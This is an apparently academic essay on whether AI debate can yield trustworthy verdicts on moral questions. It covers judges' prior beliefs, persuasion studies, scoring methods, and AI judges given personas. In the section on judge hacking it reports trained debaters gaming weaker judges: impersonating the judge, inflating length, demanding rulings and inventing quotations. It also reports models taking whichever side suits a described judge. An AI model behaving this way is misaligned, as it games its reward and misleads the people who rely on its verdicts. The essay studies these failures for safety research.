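In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other suggesting that they don't. People on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation, and reported that their views had become stronger. If AI debates had the same effects, judges with opposed beliefs would move further apart after seeing the same debate.

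The finding about ratings has held up well. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, think of more ways to refute them, and then judge them weaker. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, measured people's beliefs about eight claims and then asked them how good they found arguments of the kind people post on social media. Their ratings depended more on whether they already agreed with an argument than on its quality, though quality still mattered. In a related experiment by the same group, listed in FORRT's replication database, people preferred arguments that fitted their beliefs but also rated good arguments above inconsistent ones and appeals to authority.

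The evidence that people become more extreme is weaker. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, but they found polarisation in people's own reports of how much their opinions had changed, which are less reliable than measurements before and after. A 1996 follow-up, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens after people see mixed evidence, but not often. Some of what looks like polarisation comes from people who had no view and then formed a moderate one.

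In 20 survey experiments for his dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), the political scientist Alexander Coppock found that people changed their views slightly in the direction of the information they received, whatever their background. His book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) draws on randomised trials and describes the opposite reaction, in which people move away from the information, as "rare to nonexistent". In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue just talk data*, he gives the example of evidence that free school lunches reduce dropout rates. Supporters and opponents of the policy who saw this evidence would both become more favourable, by about the same amount, and would still disagree.

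Biased assimilation concerns how people rate an argument, and parallel movement concerns how far it moves them, so both can happen at once. An opponent of school lunches might rate the evidence for them 3 out of 10 and a supporter 8, and both could then become two points more favourable to the lunches. If both sides move by the same amount in the same direction, the gap between them stays the same. In *Conversation among critics*, a discussion of Coppock's book, Diana Mutz asked whether the book implied that the two sides would never converge.

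In a debate, as in the death penalty experiment, the judge hears two opposing cases rather than a single piece of information, and can choose which one to examine harshly. Still, the AI debate results look more like Coppock's. Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that the true statement always fitted the grounded view, and both groups moved towards the true statement. Their accuracy gap fell from about 42 points to about 26. The COVID-19 results are harder to interpret in this way, because a true claim can favour either the mainstream or the sceptical side.

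Even if two judges did move apart, neither would necessarily be unreasonable. As *Change my view* points out, rational people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence if their background beliefs differ. Suppose a debater quotes a government health agency in support of paid kidney donation. A judge who trusts the agency should become more favourable to it, but a judge who believes the agency regularly lies might reasonably become less so.

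### Who wins when people debate online

Debates between people offer much larger samples, and many are about moral questions. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, along with nearly 200,000 votes and the profiles of many voters. For political debates between a liberal and a conservative, they tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points. Knowing which debater shared the voter's ideology was enough to predict 80.4% of these votes. Features of the language, such as politeness, rhetorical questions and references to evidence, predicted 59.6%, and adding them to ideology raised the figure only to 81.8%.

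Some of that difference was inevitable. A prediction based on language is the same for every voter in a debate, so it must be wrong about some of them whenever they disagree. Durmus and Cardie calculated that even the best prediction of this kind could not exceed 75.35% accuracy, because about a quarter of the votes went against the majority in their own debate.

The 80.4% figure probably overstates how much judges' politics would matter in an AI debate. Voters could see the debaters' profiles, so some may have voted for a fellow conservative or liberal regardless of the arguments. Voters also chose which debates to judge.

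Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation on Online Debating*, later analyzed 1,635 longer debates and again found that information about the people involved predicted winners better than language did (68.4% against 60.3%). But most of that information concerned the debaters, including their experience and how often they had won before. Similarity between debater and audience alone predicted the winner 62.5% of the time, only slightly better than language.

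### Three ways to name a winner

The 2018 analysis also included voters who had changed their minds during debates about religion between an atheist and a Christian. Durmus and Cardie tried to predict which debater had convinced them. Matching voters to debaters by religion gave the right answer 65.4% of the time, and two simple features of the language did exactly as well. The comparison with politics is imperfect because the topics and voters were different, but people's identities may well have more influence on which side they favour than on which arguments change their minds.

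There are at least three ways to decide who won a debate. One is to count how many judges support each side at the end. Another is to have judges vote before and after the debate and give the win to the side that gained more support, as the American public debate series Intelligence Squared does with its audience. A third is to ask judges who argued better, whatever they think of the conclusion.

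These methods can easily produce different winners. Suppose 70 of 100 judges want to allow paid kidney donation before a debate and 60 do afterwards. The side in favour wins if the verdict depends on the judges' final positions, but the side against wins if it depends on how opinion shifted. If the judges vote on which side argued better, either side could get a majority.

A quality rating also depends on which qualities it counts. On debate.org, a debater earned three points for more convincing arguments, two for more reliable sources, and one each for better conduct and better spelling and grammar. A debater could therefore win four points to three with the less convincing arguments. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, but the AI judge tended to rate their arguments against those beliefs as clearer,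 more relevant and better supported.

If Coppock is right about parallel movement, verdicts depend much less on the judges when they are based on shifts in opinion rather than final positions. For example, Ana and Ben might rate their support for paid donation at 70 and 40 out of 100 before a debate that lowers each rating by 10 points. Ana ends at 60 and still votes yes, while Ben ends at 30 and votes no. Their final positions give opposite verdicts, but both shifts favor the side against payment.

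That might seem like a good reason to train AI on shifts, and there is also some evidence that shifts reflect the strength of arguments. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) used a statistical model to estimate how strong each side's topics were in 118 Intelligence Squared debates. The model predicted the winner 73.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% for predictions based on language alone. People who didn't know the result also rated the winning side's topics strong more often than the losing side's (44.4% against 30.1%).

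But shifts in judges' opinions are a poor guide to which answer is better. If 98 of 100 judges think slavery is wrong before a debate and 95 think so afterwards, the defender of slavery wins under this measure. A side that almost everyone already supports has hardly any votes to gain. Scoring by shifts would also reward debaters for changing judges' minds even when the judges were right to begin with. If final positions decide the result instead, a debater can win simply by being on the side the judge already favoured. Recording opinions before and after each debate, as both of the AI debate experiments did, at least lets researchers calculate both results and see how often they conflict.

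### Measuring how much the judge matters

To measure judge dependence, several people have to judge the same debate. If a share p of judges vote yes, two judges picked at random disagree when the first votes yes and the second no, or the other way round. The chance of that is

2p(1 − p),

which is 18% when p is 0.9 and never more than 50%. When p is 0.6, it gives the 48% from the Footbridge example. If every political debate on debate.org had split about 75 to 25, two random voters would have disagreed 37% of the time.

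For a small set of judges, counting the pairs directly is better, because no judge can be paired with herself. If six of ten judges vote yes, 24 of the 45 possible pairs (53%) disagree.

A debate can make judges more accurate without making them more likely to agree. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, an average of 41.3% of judges chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% chose it afterwards. If every question had matched these averages, two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed 48.5% of the time before the debate and 48.8% of the time afterwards.

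A similar formula compares two groups. If p₁ of one group and p₂ of another vote yes, two judges from different groups disagree more often than two from the same group, on average, by

(p₁ − p₂)².

With the same simplification, this extra disagreement between grounded and erroneous judges fell from about 17 percentage points before the debate to about 7 after it, so the groups became more alike. Growing disagreement among the erroneous judges, most of whom had started out making the same mistake, offset this convergence.

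To avoid that simplification, researchers need a crossed design, in which every judge sees every debate. Neither AI debate experiment used one. Carro and colleagues showed each person one debate, and Rahman and colleagues' judges each completed about nine debates on claims from a pool of 121. If one group of judges mostly saw easier debates, the effect of those debates would look like a difference between the judges.

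A crossed study would be expensive but feasible. Forty judges, 20 with each outlook, could each judge 30 debates, for a total of 1,200 verdicts. If each session took 11 minutes, as Rahman and colleagues reported, the study would take five and a half hours per judge, or 220 hours in total. Each judge should see the debates in a different random order, so that tiredness and the influence of earlier debates don't always affect the same debates.

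Judges should also see some debates twice, weeks apart, to separate stable differences between judges from noise. A 60–40 split could mean that 60% of judges always vote yes and the rest always vote no, or that every judge is unsure and votes yes 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen judges would disagree 48% of the time in both cases, but a judge would change their vote between viewings only in the second case. Replacing one judge with another would not reduce this noise.

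Researchers can also analyse an incomplete version of this design, as long as the judges overlap enough. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, adapted a model that examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Applied to debate, the chance that judge i votes for a given side in debate j is

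σ(αᵢφⱼ − βⱼ),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The judge's outlook is α, and φ is how strongly the debate divides people along that outlook. The last term, β, is how hard the side is to vote for, whoever is judging.

Suppose Ana's outlook is +1 and Ben's is −1. In a debate with φ = 2 and β = 0, Ana has an 88% chance of voting for the side and Ben has a 12% chance. In a debate with φ = 0.2 and β = −2, Ana's chance is 90% and Ben's is 86%. Ana's chance is nearly the same in both debates, so we need Ben's to see that the verdict depends much more on the judge in the first.

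Kornilova and colleagues tried the model on 6,320 debates from debate.org and 1,131 people who had voted on at least ten of them. They gave it no data on anyone's politics, but the outlooks it estimated still separated liberals from conservatives quite clearly. The features that made a side popular with everyone mostly differed from those that made it popular with one group. Style and argument quality affected general appeal, while a debater's positions on issues such as abortion and gun rights affected which voters the debater appealed to. The model's accuracy in predicting individual votes was modest, at 62.6%.

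One number per judge is also a crude summary of the value weights in the kidney example, because two people in the middle of the political scale can weigh purity and liberty very differently. Personality may matter too. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) links a more open personality to a stronger response to emotional arguments. The model can include more dimensions, but estimating them would require more verdicts from each judge.

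### From facts to moral questions

Some of these findings should carry over to contested moral questions, because moral debates are partly about facts. If Ana is wrong about whether payment drives away unpaid donors, a debater can correct her, just as a debater corrected the judges who had never heard of Concorde. The risk from a single adviser probably carries over too. Judges became more confident after a consultancy without becoming more accurate, and we have no reason to expect them to be more careful with moral questions.

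The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to moral questions. Among judges in the COVID-19 experiment who started with the wrong answer, 61.5% of those with low initial confidence corrected it after a debate, compared with 33.3% of those with high initial confidence. Many people are very confident about abortion or the death penalty, so debates on those subjects may change fewer verdicts.

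A more basic difference is that one debater was right in the factual experiments, which plausibly explains why judges switched towards the truth far more often than away from it. When people disagree because they weigh values differently, neither debater has that advantage, and there is no obvious reason for opposed judges to converge. If they did, it would be hard to tell whether they had learned something or had merely found one side more eloquent.

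Carro and colleagues name only one debate experiment on subjective questions, their own 2025 study, which used an AI judge. They plan a separate paper on such questions. Those studies therefore do not show how human judges with different values would decide the same AI debates on moral questions.

A crossed study could test this with debates like the one on kidney sales by asking judges about the facts as well as the verdict. If Ana and Ben came to agree on how many lives payment would save but still voted differently, their remaining disagreement would probably come from their values.

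## Do debaters adapt their case to the judge?

Both experiments on factual questions used ordinary models as debaters, without training them on the judges' verdicts, and Carro and colleagues hid the judges' beliefs from the debaters. A debater trained on verdicts from thousands of debates will learn whatever its judges tend to reward, even if nobody tells it anything about them.

Tailoring means choosing a position or arguments to fit what a judge already believes or values. Some tailoring is good communication, as when a doctor explains the same diagnosis differently to a nurse and a frightened child. Adapting examples and tone doesn't change the right answer to a factual question, but the answer to a contested moral question can itself shift to suit the judges.

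### Aiming at the judges who can be moved

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are the only judges a debater ever meets. Their scores on paid kidney donation were +2.6, −2.0 and +0.3, so the side in favour wins by two votes to one. The side against has room for one more paragraph, which would strengthen one of its arguments from −2 to −2.5. If the paragraph is about exploitation, Carla's score falls just below zero and the majority is now against. If it is about the sale of the body, her score falls only to zero, which is a tie. Ben cares a lot about both arguments, but he was already voting no, and Ana's score is too high for either argument to change her vote.

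The same reasoning works when votes are uncertain. Let pᵢ be the chance that judge i votes yes, and get it by applying the function σ from the persuasion model to her score. Strengthening argument k slightly then changes that chance, per point of strength, by

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)wᵢₖ,

where wᵢₖ is the weight she gives to that kind of argument. The first part is largest when a judge is at 50% and shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain. Carla votes yes 57% of the time, Ana 93% and Ben 12%. If one of them, picked at random, decides each debate, Carla's value weights count 2.3 times as much as Ben's in the debater's calculation and 3.8 times as much as Ana's.

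If all three vote and the majority wins, a judge's vote changes the verdict only when the other two disagree. Ana and Ben usually disagree, so Carla becomes even more important. Her weights then count 4.4 times as much as Ben's and 5.7 times as much as Ana's. This resembles the median voter theorem in political science, in which two candidates competing for a majority both move towards the voter in the middle.

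A debater that cannot see its judge should therefore write for the people whose votes are in doubt. If the developer replaced Ana with a second Ben, the side in favour of payment would need to persuade one of the Bens, and Carla's opinion would hardly matter. If the debaters could choose their answers, both would do better to oppose payment. Changing one judge in three would then change both the answer the AI learns to give and the arguments it gives for it.

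### Which side do models choose?

There is some direct evidence that models choose positions to suit a judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) started with 300 subjective questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and then again after it was reworded. The researchers dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. They treated a model's most frequent answer as its prior belief.

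Next, the researchers wrote descriptions of judges who would probably disagree with each model. One model, for example, prioritised duty over retribution, so its judge was a vindictive person who sympathised with vigilantes. The researchers told the model that its goal was to convince this judge, and it then chose which side to defend.

The models often dropped their own position and took the judge's when they had a description of the judge, but rarely did so without one. The difference was statistically significant in both debates and consultancies (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more often as consultants, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they faced an opponent. So having an opponent doesn't reliably make models keep their own position.

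The instructions encouraged this behaviour by making winning the goal and describing the judge. The experiment still shows that models can work out from a short description which side suits a judge, and will choose that side without being trained to.

In this study, the second speaker had an advantage in every pairing of models except one. Models also won more often when they argued for what they believed, but when GPT-5 compared their arguments for and against those beliefs, it tended to prefer the arguments against.

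A single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided all the debates in place of the described judges, with instructions to be analytical and objective. The study therefore shows which side models choose, but not whether the choice would succeed with a biased judge. Carro and colleagues list the effect of that choice on win rates as an open question. In the debates where models took turns, the debaters' instructions also told them to convince the described judge, so some may have appealed to vigilante sympathies that the actual judge did not have.

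Using one judge also makes the finding about beliefs harder to interpret. Whichever models were debating, Haiku picked the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, which suggests that its own opinions mattered a great deal. Some of the questions were also rather one-sided, such as whether a personal trainer should invent certifications. Carro and colleagues suggest that models argue better for what they believe. But if Haiku mostly shared the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when defending those opinions even if they argued no better for them.

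### Arguing in the judge's own terms

A debater that has to defend a fixed side can still choose which values to appeal to. Moral reframing is psychologists' term for arguing for a position using the moral foundations that matter most to the audience. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013) with a message that appealed to purity by presenting pollution as contamination. Among people who read it, the usual difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

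In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer ran six studies on issues including same-sex marriage and military spending. Conservatives were more favourable to same-sex marriage after a message that presented gay couples as patriotic Americans than after one about fairness. When participants were asked to persuade the other side, most appealed to their own values rather than the other side's, a habit that a debater trained on verdicts would not have.

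A much larger experiment suggests that the effects are small. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including one that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity. The most effective of the eleven raised support for climate policy by only 2.6%, and the effects were largely limited to people who were not climate sceptics. The researchers assigned messages at random instead of matching them to people's politics, so this was not a replication of Feinberg and Willer, but it makes me doubt that one reframed message usually closes a political gap.

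AI could tailor its case to each individual. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without them, its odds were about 21% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

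*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found much less benefit from personalisation. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. On average, personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%.

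The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study compared GPT-4 with people, so its figure combines the effect of personalisation with any advantage GPT-4 already had. GPT-4's advantage was 81% with personal facts and 21% without them, which implies that the facts raised its odds by roughly half, but with only 900 participants that estimate is very imprecise. The larger study gives a better estimate of the effect of personalisation itself.

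Tailoring may still matter in debate. Personalisation experiments measure what a persuader gains from knowing about one person, compared with using a message that already suits most of the audience. A debater trained on a pool of judges would learn to suit most of the audience. The models in these experiments also had to move people towards a position that someone else had picked, whereas a debater that can choose its own answer may not need to change anyone's mind.

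### Judge hacking

Unlike tailoring a case to what the judge cares about, judge hacking exploits her mistakes, which in principle she would want to correct. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) issued a "call for solutions" to it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues summarise their argument, systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, so judges need to perform well on the claims an adversary can steer them towards, not just on typical ones.

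Suppose a judge is wrong about one claim in 100, and a debater could build its case on any of 200 claims. If her errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that she is wrong about at least one of the 200. A judge who is 99% accurate on an ordinary test might therefore be misled in most debates by a debater that can find her errors. Her errors may not be independent, but a systematic weakness may be even easier to find because it recurs across debates.

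Liu and colleagues tested four such weaknesses in their detective-story experiment: length, jargon, logical fallacies and anchoring, which is people's tendency to give extra weight to the information that comes first. They wrote an ordinary debate for each of four stories, and then 64 manipulated versions. Half of these helped the side accusing the real culprit, and half the side accusing an innocent suspect. The 369 participants earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

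The overall shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side is fairly convincing, but the experiment doesn't show which technique caused it. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was significant alone, which is unsurprising because at most about 80 people saw each technique. The debaters were instructed to use these tricks, and the study did not test whether training would lead them to discover such tricks themselves.

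In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker model that judged its solutions. When the solver had no opponent, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

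When the team added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy peaked slightly higher than without the critic (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed near its peak. But the critic also learned to hack the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to the team's post about the work. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented the collapse, although the critic still used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule in its favour. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations.

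The team thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. It also describes parallel work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Judges that are copies of the model in training may be no safer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that once a model has seen an answer, its verdict does not reliably track whether that answer is correct.

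In the DeepMind experiments, some critics had instructions to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. After training, they behaved just like critics with instructions to attack, because training rewarded attacking. In debates on moral questions, an instruction not to pander to the judge would probably lose its effect in the same way if pandering won debates.

The team also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge's errors may be similar on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Judges also weigh values similarly from question to question, so a debater that discovers its judges care a lot about liberty can use that in debates on kidney sales, drug laws and school uniforms.

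The DeepMind team could detect the hacking because every problem had a known answer. If a debater won more and more debates about kidney sales, its developers couldn't tell from the rewards alone whether it was finding better reasons or learning what its judges like to hear.

### Would an opponent expose the pandering?

When a debater panders to the judge, its opponent has a good reason to point it out. That should help against judge hacking, because most people who learn that jargon impressed them would want to discount it. It is less clear why pointing it out would help when the debater has appealed to something the judge really values.

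Suppose a debater tells Ana that payment for kidneys respects people's freedom to decide about their own bodies. The opponent replies that the debater is only saying this because Ana cares about liberty. Ana can agree with the reply and still vote yes, because it only tells her about the debater's motives. It doesn't have to change how much weight she gives liberty or how strong the argument is.

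The opponent would do better to argue that the appeal misuses her value. It could present evidence that many sellers are in debt and have no real alternative, so payment does little for their freedom. If this persuaded Ana to lower her rating of the liberty argument from +1 to −1 and of the exploitation argument from −2 to −3.5, her score would fall from +2.6 to −0.15 and she would vote no, even though her values hadn't changed. The opponent can also ask whether she would accept the same argument for letting people sell their votes. If she wouldn't, she has to qualify her principle or explain the difference, which is the kind of revision that reflective equilibrium requires.

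So exposing an appeal works when the judge has her own reason to care. The appeal may rest on a false claim or leave out something else she values, or she may reject the same principle in other cases. If none of these applies, the opponent can point only to a disagreement with her.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, on tasks with right answers, debate reliably helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A critic could easily know more than Ana about the kidney trade, but it is hard to say what it would mean for it to know better than she does how much liberty should count.

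The detective-story experiment offers limited evidence about whether noticing manipulation makes people less likely to choose the manipulated side. The 88 participants who correctly identified that side, only 30% of those who could have, chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Participants also identified the manipulated side after giving their verdicts, so people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

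More importantly, nobody in those debates pointed the tricks out, because Liu and colleagues manipulated one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the ordinary debate. The 8.6-point shift is therefore the effect of a trick that the opponent ignores. A live opponent might reduce the shift by objecting, or might copy the trick.

Letting debaters answer each other may encourage them to pander and still help the judge focus on the substance. In the DeepMind experiments with the weakened judge, a solver that could answer the critic responded to its bluster with capital letters and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In a moral debate, two pandering debaters might at least remind the judge of more of her values than one would.

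That benefit disappears if both debaters take the judge's side, which the original protocol allows. Developers can prevent this by assigning one debater to oppose whatever the other says, as the DeepMind team did with its critic.

Even then, the critic may have limited influence on the final answer, because the DeepMind team keeps only the solver's first answer once training is over. With judges like Ana, the critic would expose weak arguments for paying kidney donors, and the solver would learn to make a case for payment that those judges can't fault. With judges like Ben, the solver would learn to make an equally careful case against payment.

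## Can AI models stand in for human judges of different outlooks?

Hiring thousands of people like Ana and Ben to provide rewards would be expensive for a developer. At the 11 minutes per session that Rahman and colleagues reported, 100,000 verdicts would take people more than 18,000 hours. AI judges are so much cheaper that the 2026 project by Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers also justify replacing human judges by pointing out that models agree well with people on tasks such as mathematics and writing, and give balanced answers to controversial questions. We can't infer from either fact how a model will judge a debate about selling kidneys.

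The simplest way to give an AI judge an outlook is to describe a person in its instructions. The description can state a belief the person holds, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never flew, or list details such as age, education and politics, which researchers call persona prompting.

The alternative is to change the model's internal activity while it runs. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for a direction in those numbers, called a persona vector, that is associated with a particular character or belief. They keep the activity along that direction within chosen limits, which Carro and colleagues call persona capping. This method requires access to the model's internals, so they could use it only on models with public weights.

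### Judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debates that they had shown to people, and told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from either the grounded (true) or the erroneous (false) belief about each topic. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the human results for comparison:

| Judge and format | Grounded, before | Grounded, after | Erroneous, before | Erroneous, after |
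|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 61.7 | 70.2 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4 | 93.4 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92 | 75 | 11 | 21 |

Claude's overall accuracy hardly changed after the debates, because each group moved slightly further towards its assigned belief. Consultancy instead pulled both groups towards the middle. This difference may arise because a debate always contains some arguments for the assigned belief, whereas a consultant who argues against it offers none.

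The gap between the two groups of Claude judges rose from 78 points to 85 during the debates. By the earlier formula, the extra disagreement between the groups rose from 61 percentage points to 73. A developer who relied on these AI judges would conclude that debate widens the gap between opposed groups, but it brought the human judges closer together.

Other models behaved differently. The accuracy of erroneous judges rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with GPT-5.2. Overall accuracy rose significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but not for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. So judges with the same false belief became more or less accurate after reading the same debates, depending on the model.

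Carro and colleagues tried persona capping on three small open models. Combining it with a stated belief and a demographic persona worked best, with the judges' initial answers matching the assigned belief 79% of the time. This was significantly better than capping alone, but not significantly better than the other methods. The judges' average accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points after the debates with every method. The losses were mostly among grounded judges when capping was used, but both groups got worse without it.

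These judges differ from mistaken people in what they already know. With no assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was usually right even before a debate, so its training data probably contained most of the relevant facts. A person who has never heard of Concorde can learn about it from the debate, but a Claude judge assigned a false belief probably already has the information and has been told to believe otherwise. The judge was also told to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, yet to revise it if the debate gave good enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat these instructions as conflicting, in which case the results partly measure how it balances them.

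### Better judges, but not better copies

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports much better results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions that matched their human judges on traits including age, education, politics and beliefs about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. These persona-based judges were right 77.3% of the time after debates, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

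Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies assigned beliefs. Carro and colleagues assigned false beliefs that pointed directly to the false answers. In the other study, a persona who distrusts official advice on COVID-19 can still accept that a cloth mask filters less well than a surgical one, so the persona was less likely to override what the model had learned in training. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that assigned beliefs may have overridden the models' knowledge more strongly in their study.

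However, an AI judge that is more accurate than the person it represents is not a faithful copy. Rahman and colleagues also ran AI judges on the claims their human judges had assessed. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. For sceptical judges, adding a persona lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%. The resemblance is modest, since two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. Personas did help under consultancy, where they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

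For factual questions, a model's extra accuracy may matter more than its resemblance to the people it stands in for. There is no accuracy to gain on contested moral questions, where the reason for describing Ben to a model is to find out what people like Ben would decide.

### The model's own leanings

A model already has moral leanings before anyone asks it to judge as a particular person would. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behavior in 116 scenarios was, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario, a teenager laughs at an amputee. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenarios for a study published in 2015.

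On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. The difference was largest for loyalty. Graham and colleagues found roughly the same overall pattern among American liberals. At almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

Kirgis treats the results as preliminary because they rest on one human sample and a fairly small number of questions, and because they don't show which part of training produced the leanings. He suggests that the models may rate disloyalty leniently because companies train them to be honest, and loyalty often conflicts with honesty. In the kidney debate, a judge with these leanings would care less than most Americans about the sale of the body and more about liberty, and both differences favour payment.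 But it would also care more about fairness, so it would give more weight to the argument about exploiting the poor.

The models also differ from each other. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 dilemmas that had divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In debates without a judge, two or three models gave verdicts on who was at fault, read each other's reasons and could change their verdicts, so they were more like jurors than debaters.

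GPT-4.1 initially sided with the poster in about 80% of the dilemmas, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 51% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathetic dialogue. Replacing one AI judge with another could therefore change the verdict on a moral question, as replacing one human judge with another can.

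When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When they took turns, speaking order strongly affected GPT-4.1 and Gemini, which tended to follow verdicts that other models had already given. Claude followed earlier verdicts much less. GPT-4.1 therefore seems hard to sway in one format and easy to sway in the other, so a developer can't tell from a single format how easily an AI judge changes its verdict.

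A model that gives balanced answers may not be a balanced judge either. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models on questions with no consensus, including moral dilemmas on which people had split fairly evenly. The models often called such questions debatable when they answered them directly, but when they judged debates on them, they gave neutral verdicts 35 to 75 percentage points less often, depending on the model.

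The share of ties also depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever models were debating. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance. Tie rates alone can't establish that, because a judge could declare the same number of ties and still pick different winners. But the conclusion fits the earlier finding that Haiku usually chose the same answer to a subjective question, whichever model argued for it.

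A single judge can reasonably take a side, as Ana and Ben both do. It is a problem, though, if a developer asks one model for a thousand verdicts on a question that divides people evenly and almost all of them favour the same side. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) points out that such answers are repeated samples from one system, not answers from independent respondents. For the same reason, copies of a model on a panel will tend to share its errors.

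### Real variation or stereotypes?

Personas are supposed to give a single model the variety of outlooks it lacks. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested this by having 20 models judge 500 invented criminal cases, using 12 juror profiles ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Simulated conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than liberal ones, and jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their politics. Both patterns match research on human juries.

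However, GPT-5.4 wrote the profiles, and they nearly determined the result. One described a law firm assistant as a liberal who scored +3 on a political scale and was likely to emphasise defendants' rights. A model given this description would be expected to convict less readily. The study shows that simulated jurors can differ in the right direction, but provides much less evidence about whether they differ by the right amount.

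Studies often find that simulated groups of people differ from each other far more than the real groups do. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model.

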